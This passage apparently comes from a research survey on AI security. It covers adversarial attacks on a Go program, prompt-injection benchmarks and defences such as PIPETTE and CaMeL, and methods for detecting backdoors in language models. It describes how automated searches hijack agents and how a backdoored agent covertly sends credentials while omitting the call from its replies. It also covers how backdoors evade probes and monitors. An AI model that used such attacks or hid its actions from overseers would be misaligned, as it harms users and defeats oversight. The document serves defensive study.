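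For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat the opponents from the first eight rounds, but the ninth-round opponent won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. An opponent trained separately, with less than 5% of the program's computing, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

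They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently. The new network lost to ring-shaped groups too, so the old design was not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself.

The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board* (2024) notes that the successful attacks on defended programs took more computing than attacks on the undefended one, and most opponents won less often when the program searched more deeply.

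Go should be an easy setting for building a reliable system. The program is far better than any human, the attacker has few options, and defending against attackers need not make the program play worse against everyone else. Even in Go, a good average record is weak evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case.

Newer experiments on other tasks partly support the earlier findings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies for a two-player game by training a new opponent against each one. Policies trained against varied opponents were harder to exploit, but every policy eventually lost more than half its games to its new opponent.

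*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) had a better result. Its controllers steer the turbines of a wind farm while an attacker feeds them false sensor readings. A controller trained in an arms race between attackers and defenders still produced 8% more power than the baseline in its worst case, while two others lost 32% and 39%. However, the study used attackers from its own training methods, so the controller may do worse against unfamiliar ones. The Go program also did well against the opponents it had practised with.

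### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of an email as one stream of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, but the model has only learned to respect them, and nothing forces it to. Prompt injection exploits this. If a customer writes a note telling a dispatch agent to release someone else's parcel, the agent may treat the instruction as if it came from the company.

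The agent has to ignore the planted text and use the rest of the note, because the dispatcher's request is legitimate and the note holds information the agent needs. It cannot protect itself by refusing to continue, as a chatbot can when a user asks for something harmful.

AgentDojo, published in 2024, is the usual test. It gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, then pairs ordinary tasks with tasks planted by an attacker. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 such pairs and explains the benchmark's three scores: how often the agent finishes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's task. An agent can do both tasks in one run, so finishing the user's task under attack does not mean it resisted.

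*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on all four parts of AgentDojo and found that their behaviour varied substantially.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, attacked several open models with two automated searches, which could make about 250 attempts on each of 40 AgentDojo pairs. Without an added defence, the searches hijacked Qwen3.6-27B on 40% and 70% of the pairs. They hijacked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 50% and 92.5%, although OpenAI had trained that model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, the researchers picked these pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them against a smaller model. The rates for AgentDojo as a whole would probably be lower.

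### Why the attacker must know the defence

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks measures how well a defence stops those attacks. A defence can do well by recognising their wording, which a real attacker will change. The attacker may also read the paper that describes the defence, or buy the same product and practise on it. Repetition alone also helps the attacker. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 250 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

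When attackers know a defence and adapt to it, most of its apparent protection often disappears. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which such attackers achieved success rates above 90% against many published defences.

Ma and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker that did not know which defence was in place and learned only whether an attempt had worked. They ran ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attacker got past four of them. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. The attacker did not get past Progent, which restricts the tool calls the agent may make and does not try to recognise the attack.

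### Training the model to ignore planted text

Developers can apply adversarial training to prompt injection too. They run automated attacks on their own agent, collect the ones that work and train the agent on them. In the basic version, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without doing the injected one, and 0 otherwise.

This can make an agent overly cautious. A run in which the agent ignores the planted text but gives up halfway scores 0, the same as a run in which the attacker takes over, so the score doesn't show which mistake to correct. He and colleagues saw this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which finished 40.21% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training and 29.90% after one round. Training the model to copy recorded good runs left it at 15.46%.

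Their own method, PIPETTE, trains the agent with feedback on each token. It compares how likely the model is to produce the token when told to ignore the planted text and when told to obey it, and rewards tokens that are more likely in the first case. The agent also learns to check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B finished 41.24% of ordinary tasks.

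On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE blocked more attacks than SecOPD, another trained defence. The two searches hijacked the undefended model on 40% and 70% of the hard pairs. These rates fell to 15% and 30% with SecOPD, and to 2.5% and 5% with PIPETTE. SecOPD reduced the share of ordinary tasks finished from 93.81% to 84.54%, while PIPETTE reduced it only to 92.78%. PIPETTE did worst on GPT-OSS-20B, where the stronger search succeeded on four of the 40 pairs. The searches used a small attacking model with 4 billion parameters, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

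### A larger collection of attacks, a weaker defence

PIPETTE grew out of a finding that He and colleagues published in November 2026. They ran two existing tools that learn to write attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks on 47.5% of the 40 hard pairs, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks on 27.5%.

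They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and with attacks from PIPETTE's own attack tool. The table gives the worst result among the three unfamiliar attacks, with the number of hijacked pairs out of 40.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
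| Qwen3-4B, copying good runs | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying good runs | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models and gave weaker protection in three of the four rows. But in every row except the top one, the gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith is only one or two pairs, which chance could easily produce. Even the top row's 19 against 11 is uncertain, because with 40 pairs the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 32% to 64% and from about 15% to 44%. The experiment supports the claim that a larger collection doesn't guarantee better protection, but it is much weaker evidence that a larger collection weakens protection.

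PIPETTE's tool collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and gave the best protection in every row, so the number of attacks cannot be the problem. He and colleagues think the problem is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it gets as much reward for rewording the trick as for finding a new one, so the agent trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks. Their tool gives extra reward for a successful attack that the tricks already collected do not explain.

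To check this, the researchers scored each collection from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the tricks in a separate set of attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's tool reached about 0.60. A language model did the scoring, and Help Net Security notes that the researchers have not compared its scores with human judgement. The collections also differ in size and sampling, so repetition may be only part of the explanation.

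### Keeping instructions and data apart

A different kind of defence limits what can happen if the model obeys planted text. CaMeL, a design from 2025, is the best-known example, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. Suppose a dispatcher asks an agent to read a customer's note and move the drop-off point to the place given in the note.

1. A planner model, which receives the dispatcher's request but never the note, writes a short program: fetch the note, extract the place, set the drop-off point.
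2. A reader model, which has no tools, reads the note and returns the place.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a written policy. The policy might accept a drop-off point taken from a note only if it lies in that customer's garden.

Planted instructions to release another parcel do not change the list of steps, because the planner wrote the program without them in its input. They can still corrupt the value the reader returns. An attacker could therefore move the drop-off point, and only the policy could prevent this.

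*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical proof of this protection. If the software labels a piece of data as untrusted, changing that data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. In the paper's example, an agent sends an email whose subject and body must be trusted, while the address comes from an untrusted message. The attacker's message cannot change the subject or body, but the theorem does not protect the address. Like a shield's proof, the theorem depends on people having written the right policy and labelled the data correctly.

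The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader. Text planted in the database still caused the system to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator had correctly treated the text as data, but then included the text in its request to the sending agent, whose planner trusts everything in a request.

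They prove that, under a mild assumption, every system of this type with more than one agent and any untrusted source has the gap. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure probably understates the risk of protecting each agent separately, since an attack aimed at the gap did work. Agents completed less work with multi-CaMeL, but the reduction was modest for the most capable models.

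### Comparing the two defences

He and colleagues ran CaMeL and PIPETTE on the same two small models, using five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo pairs each. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Model | Defence | Carried out the planted task | Finished the user's task under attack | Finished the user's task with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
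| Qwen3-4B | CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.48% | 33.05% | 40.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CaMeL | 1.33% | 27.95% | 41.24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 39.05% | 41.24% |

The trained defence performs better, particularly in useful work under attack. But the researchers who ran the comparison had designed one of the two defences, and small models are poor at writing the programs that CaMeL needs. The attacks were also fixed. He and colleagues used their adaptive searches only on trained models, where PIPETTE's hijack rate rose from under 1% on average to as much as 10% on the hard pairs. An attacker who rewrites the planted text 250 times cannot change CaMeL's plan, because the planner never reads it.

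*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether planted text could get Llama-3.1-8B to leak a secret. When the attacks used reworded requests, the undefended model leaked the secret in 21.2% of 80 attempts, and a version trained with the published defence SecAlign leaked it in 32.5%. A simple split between planner and reader leaked nothing and still produced a good summary in nine runs out of ten. The tasks were short and their steps did not depend on the page's contents, which suits a fixed plan. The paper notes that CaMeL loses much more useful work when the next step depends on what the agent has just read.

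Separation has the stronger evidence for actions that are hard to undo, such as releasing a parcel or paying a refund, because its protection does not depend on the model's judgement. A fixed plan may be too restrictive for open-ended work, in which case training is more practical. A company could also use a trained model as the reader inside a separated design, although He and colleagues did not test that combination.

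Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left open and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the material asked. Separating the planner from untrusted text works only if the planner can determine the steps from the user's request. It can do this with "Move the drop-off point to the place in the note", but with "do what the note asks" the steps have to come from the untrusted text.

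## Experiments on detecting and reporting tampering

Defences against poisoned data and planted instructions sometimes fail, so an operator also needs ways to detect tampering that has succeeded. A delivery company could check its dispatch agent's training data, its weights, its activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt), or its messages and actions during use. The options depend on the company's access, and if it downloaded a finished model, it probably has no training data to check.

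### Filtering the training data

Many filters for training text look for wording that seems out of place. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look instead for words that influence a classifier's answer too much, even if they fit the subject. Suppose the company is training a classifier to label customers' messages "safe to act on" or "needs a check", and someone has planted examples that link an ordinary word to "safe to act on". The filter has five steps:

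1. Train a small temporary classifier on a balanced sample of the data.
2. Take each message labelled "safe to act on", remove one word at a time, and record how far the classifier's score for that label falls.
3. Average the falls for each word over all the messages that contain it.
4. Flag the words with the highest averages and delete the "safe to act on" messages that contain them.
5. Train the real classifier on the remaining messages.

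Afane and colleagues tested SCOUT, a filter that looks for planted words by measuring how much a classifier's score falls when each word is removed. If removing "thanks" lowers the score by 0.1 on average and removing the planted word lowers it by 4, the planted word stands out. They designed three attacks using words that belong naturally in their texts, such as medical terms. They report that SCOUT detected these attacks as well as cruder ones and kept the classifier accurate on clean inputs. The filter made one training run take 19% to 32% longer.

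SCOUT cannot show whether anyone has tampered with the company's data, because it always flags a fixed share of the words. With 5,000 words and a cut-off at the top 1%, it would flag 50 words even in a clean data set. The company would also have to repeat the search for every label an attacker might favour. Web text for pretraining has no labels, so the method does not carry over to the planted text used to backdoor command-line agents in the experiments described earlier.

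### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

The US research agency IARPA funded work on backdoors in finished models for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but the oddities are harder to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

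Inversion is hard for language models because there are so many possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ phrases of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, shrink the search by using the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

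1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. Poisoned models often reproduce planted examples, including the trigger.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Score each fragment x by how much it changes the model's processing of a few ordinary questions, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
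4. Put each of the ten in front of other questions and check whether the answers change drastically.

The score in step 3 is an average over the questions p:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the question. It is low for a trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it usually falls when a trigger steers the model towards one behaviour. D is based on the probability of the model's normal answer, which a trigger also lowers. γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

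Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that had learned to give one fixed reply after a trigger. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code. When it missed a model, the trigger either had not appeared among the recurring fragments or had not scored among the best ten. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

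The 41 models shared one trigger and one reply, so the result is better evidence about different models and training methods than about different attacks. Step 4 also used separate tests for fixed replies and insecure code. A backdoor that made an agent release parcels would need its own test, so someone would have to think of that kind of harm in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with context, or train the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

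### Planted triggers and ordinary weaknesses

A phrase that makes a model misbehave isn't necessarily a planted trigger, because clean models have weaknesses too. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, such as a classifier's learned association between cows and grass. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, studied the problem with about 800 backdoored language models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

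Three automated searches that use the model's gradients never found a planted trigger. They found general-purpose strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger in a list of candidates, but not how to find the candidates. A scanner that recovers memorised examples could supply such a list.

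In some models the ranking meant little because almost anything worked. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first place was meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second measurement for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)

Here σ measures how strongly the input affects the way the weights control refusal, or another behaviour the defender is worried about. Planted triggers lowered σ much more than other strings that caused misbehaviour did, and keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false positives. However, the method's description uses a cut-off of 0.70, so the threshold needs testing on new models.

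An operator deciding whether to use a model may not care if a weakness is deliberate, since an accidental one also makes the model unsafe. The difference matters to an operator who wants to report a supplier for sabotage.

### Why most alarms may be false

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have a 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5% chance of passing all 13, so the result only rules out false-positive rates above roughly 20%.

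This matters because poisoned models are probably rare. Let π be the share of models that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned models that the scanner detects, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a site that hosts models scans 10,000 of them, 10 of which are poisoned. If the scanner detects 88% of poisoned models, as it did with fixed replies, it would find about nine of the 10.

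| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

By the rule of three used earlier for accident rates, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A second check on the flagged models helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would leave about eight real alarms and one false alarm. But two checks that both react to odd behaviour would tend to make mistakes on the same unusual models.

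Some scanners avoid false positives by rarely giving a definite result. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested one such scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five poisoned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A "backdoored" label from this scanner is therefore informative, but the scanner could not clear any of the clean models for use.

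### Comparing a model with a clean one

If the operator has a trusted original, comparing the two files reveals any change to the weights. Tanveer planted a backdoor in a model with 2.8 billion parameters by changing about 5,600 of them (0.0002%) in under six minutes. On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, so a quick trial would have missed the change.

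Comparing a model's weights with the base model's is harder when the supplier has legitimately trained the model further, since all the weights may then have moved. For *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) therefore trained clean twins of the poisoned models, using the same recipe without the poisoned examples. The poisoned models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model as the twins' had. Ordinary users can't make a twin because they would need the supplier's recipe and data, which the supplier may misdescribe.

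Activations can also reveal a backdoor as it operates. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes to detect planted backdoors in models. They recorded the activations for pairs of contrasting texts, used the differences to find a direction in the network, and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than an untriggered one. Some worked even though the contrasting texts had nothing to do with the trigger. According to the same analysis, the activation pattern may be different in another model family, or in a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

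Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no examples of the hidden behaviour. Their method starts with a public model that the defender trusts, which may come from a different family than the suspect model:

1. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the trusted model until its own activations on those prompts match, by minimising the sum of ‖h_trusted − h_suspect‖² over all prompts and layers.
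3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal processing without learning the hidden behaviour. Large differences between the two models mark prompts that set off the backdoor and also prompts on related subjects. If a backdoor in a dispatch agent responded to complaints about damaged parcels, questions about insurance might also rank high and give the company a clue to the trigger.

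Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. They had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. A company with a narrower collection might find no clue to the backdoor. The method also only ranks the prompts, so a person has to read the top ones and decide whether they suggest a backdoor.

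An attacker who knows about such methods can train a backdoored model to keep its activations normal on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this training could not hide a backdoor from their method without weakening the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues tried similar training on their own models, backdoors that made a model's tone negative still worked 68% of the time in the small models where training succeeded. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this training, and the largest models tested lost much of their general ability.

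Two further experiments split activations into many separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) did this for the difference in activations between a small model and its backdoored version. The best feature responded to 25% of triggered prompts and to no others. This was the highest share possible, because a feature counted as active only on its top 5% of prompts, and a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger. But Kumar chose the best feature using prompts labelled as triggered or not, which a defender wouldn't have. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the backdoored behaviour, so switching off a feature that detects the trigger may leave the backdoor working.

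Detecting a trigger is easier than identifying it, particularly when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Checking inputs and actions during use

STRIP, which Afane and colleagues describe, checks a live input by making many altered copies of the message and classifying each one. The answers for an ordinary message vary as its words change, but a trigger tends to force the same answer every time, so STRIP flags messages whose answers vary too little. Afane and colleagues report that methods of this kind fail against triggers that fit naturally into the text.

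Every live check needs a threshold, and the false-positive rate in use can differ from the intended rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set a detector's threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. On 50 other clean prompts, the rate was between 5.2% and 7.6% in all eight settings tested.

Pallakonda and colleagues monitor an agent's actions instead of its inputs. They fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to add a hidden tool call that sends the user's credentials to an outsider whenever a certain condition appears in the agent's context. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Alignment tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from their clean counterparts. Hughes and colleagues had found that poisoning could shift scores on one truthfulness test by up to 10 percentage points, but on that test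 the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. Ordinary test scores are therefore an unreliable sign of tampering.

The monitor checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier rates the call's danger in about four milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. Every version in the table caught all the malicious calls.

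| Monitor | Legitimate calls wrongly flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and a 2-billion-parameter judge | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

The malicious calls were all identical, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises one attack in many conversations. An even smaller judge, with 0.8 billion parameters, overruled the classifier on two malicious calls and let them through. The delay would probably be shorter in practice because, judging by the figures, almost a third of the test calls were malicious. With hardly any malicious calls, the classifier would send about 16% of calls to the judge instead of 43%, and the average delay with the 2-billion-parameter judge would fall to about 200 milliseconds.

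Pallakonda and colleagues also found that a backdoor can leak. When they set the model to choose its words very randomly, it made the hidden call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while its clean twins never did in 12,000 trials. They recognised the call because they had planted it, but a defender who did not know it would need a detector, and even a 1.73% false-positive rate is almost as high as the leak rate. The leak is much larger if the attacker uses too much poison. Of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean examples, 20 misbehaved on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only five of the other 36.

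### Whether a model can report its own tampering

An agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence of what it did. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, backdoored agents never mentioned the hidden call in their replies at normal settings. The original model, when shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The agents learned to omit the call from training examples in which the reply described only the legitimate work, without being rewarded for silence.

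Researchers have nevertheless trained models to report some kinds of tampering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering, in which someone adds a list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, pushing it towards a concept such as "London". They trained the models on 500 concepts to report whether they had been steered and towards what, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of the interventions, up from 7.9% before the training, and named the concept in 71.2%. The two weakest detected only 43% and 50%.

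In the main test, none of the seven models raised a false alarm when there was no steering. In a separate test that varied the position of the steering in the prompt, one of them had false-positive rates of 4% to 6%. Detection also depended on how the researchers had calculated the steering vectors. The detection rate was at least 64% when the vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, and at most 9% when they did not. An attacker who used a different kind of intervention would probably go unnoticed.

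The training also made the models easier to manipulate. On factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before. One model went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to 23% without any steering. Another's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although a weaker version of the training recovered part of the loss. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the computation that produces the report does not feed back into the computation that produces the answer. A drone trained this way might report that someone was steering it and still fly where the attacker wanted.

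Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained poisoned models to name their own triggers. The models they tested could not do this without special training. Training on reversed examples, in which the model suggests a prompt that might have led to a given response, barely helped. The best of 200 guesses still overlapped with the true trigger by an average of only 2% in one model and 4% in the other.

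They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the software attaches it to ten requests that the model should refuse. The reward depends on how often the model then complies and on how short the trigger is. After a period without progress, the models quite suddenly began to name their triggers accurately. Filtering inputs for the recovered triggers detected attacks with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five types of backdoor.

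This differs from a confession because the training rewards guesses that work. The result is more trustworthy because the operator can test the proposed trigger instead of taking the model's word. But the method assumes that the operator knows what harm the backdoor causes. The reversed examples also come from the original, poisoned training data, which the company that trained the model has but a customer who downloaded it does not. The operator learns something when a proposed trigger works, but almost nothing when the model reports that it has no backdoor.

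### Signatures and records

A developer can show that a model is genuine by signing it, which involves calculating a short fingerprint of the file and processing it with a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot forge the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a signature check would catch an edit like Tanveer's if someone made it after signing. A fingerprint alone is weaker because, as Tanveer points out, an attacker who supplies a malicious file can calculate a new fingerprint to go with it.

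A signature doesn't show that the developer is honest. In the experiments of Pallakonda and colleagues, the publisher is the attacker and could sign the backdoored model correctly. They also warn that volunteers who compress popular models to run on ordinary computers could add a backdoor. The original developer's signature does not cover these compressed versions, so a company should check who signed the exact file it runs.

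Provenance records list where a model came from, including its base model, data sets and training steps. Reese and colleagues recommend checking them but consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. The records are most useful after researchers find that a data set has been poisoned, because a company with good records can then identify within minutes which of its models were trained on it. This depends on honest entries, so each supplier should sign its own part.

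An operator also needs a reliable history of what the system did. A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a fingerprint function, and hₙ is stored with entry n. If someone later changes entry 50, h₅₀ no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all or cut off the end, so the drone should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a computer that the attacker cannot reach. The evidence for this protection is mathematical and relies on the difficulty of finding two records with the same fingerprint. The fingerprints do not ensure that entries are true when recorded, so a compromised drone can still log a false position.

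### Alarms and safe states

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 5,000 legitimate tool calls a day would trigger about 87 false alarms. Checking each one for three minutes would take over four hours a day, and the reviewer may start approving everything. Pallakonda and colleagues describe the same shift among people who run agents on their own computers, who check each call at first but switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable.

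The system can also move to a safe state before anyone responds. For a software agent, this could mean holding the tool call and cutting off the agent's access to payments. A drone could switch to a backup controller and land. The best evidence that an automatic response helps comes from the simulated robot arm described earlier, which left its workspace far less often when an alarm stopped it, although those tests used faults rather than attacks.

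Entering a safe state at the wrong moment can be dangerous, as when the two Amazon test drones stopped their propellers in mid-air. An attacker who learns how to set off the alarm could also ground a whole fleet without taking control of any drone. Engineers therefore need to choose a response that is tolerable even when the alarm is false, such as slowing down and hovering while a second sensor checks whether the problem is real.

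The operator must be able to trust a monitor's signal even if an attacker controls the monitored system. The monitor should run on separate hardware, sign its messages with a key that the main computer cannot read, and get its information from its own sensors or directly from the tool calls. An attacker could still block its messages, but if the monitor sends a signed "all clear" every few seconds, the operator can treat silence as an alarm. The operator must also be able to trust its own staff, because an employee with the signing key could approve a tampered model.

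After a real alarm, the safest course is usually to reinstall a signed copy from before the tampering. If no clean copy exists, the operator can try to train the backdoor away. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a method that works without knowing the trigger (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's behaviour. Training the second backdoor away then removed almost all the surviving originals, although traces of the trigger remained in the model's internal layers. When a model had two to four original backdoors, planting another erased only about 36%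 of them.

Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, so it would have to redeploy the retrained agent without knowing whether the backdoor was gone. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from the IARPA programme that existing methods can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

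## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Field records can show how often a safeguard works in ordinary service, which experiments cannot. To do so, they must count both the events and the opportunities for them, such as flights or miles, because twelve crashes in a thousand flights is far worse than twelve in a billion. Two of the best records of automatic safety in use come from fighter aircraft and driverless cars. Researchers have counted some tampering attempts, but nobody knows how many systems those attempts reached.

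### Taking over from a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops a fighter aircraft from flying into the ground when its pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. It is a backup for the pilot and, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), contains no machine learning. Lockheed Martin, its maker, says in *Auto GCAS* that the software uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If it is, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

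The engineers ranked the system's requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main purpose last. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter units, likewise requires that the system activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The software therefore waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. If it acted earlier, it would interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose, and they might stop using it. Pilots can also override it.

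How late the software can safely act depends on the dive. In a 60-degree dive at 200 m/s, gravity cancels about 1g of the 5g pull, so roughly 4g bends the jet's path upwards, along an arc with a radius of 200²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 m. The jet loses half that radius in height, or 510 m, as it levels out. If rolling the wings level takes a second, it loses another 170 m, so the software must act at least 680 m above the ground. In a 30-degree dive at the same speed, the software could wait until about 240 m.

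According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, engineers can update software that simulates an escape manoeuvre during flight as conditions change, but its predictions may become less accurate for longer manoeuvres. The method works well for a pull-up that takes a few seconds.

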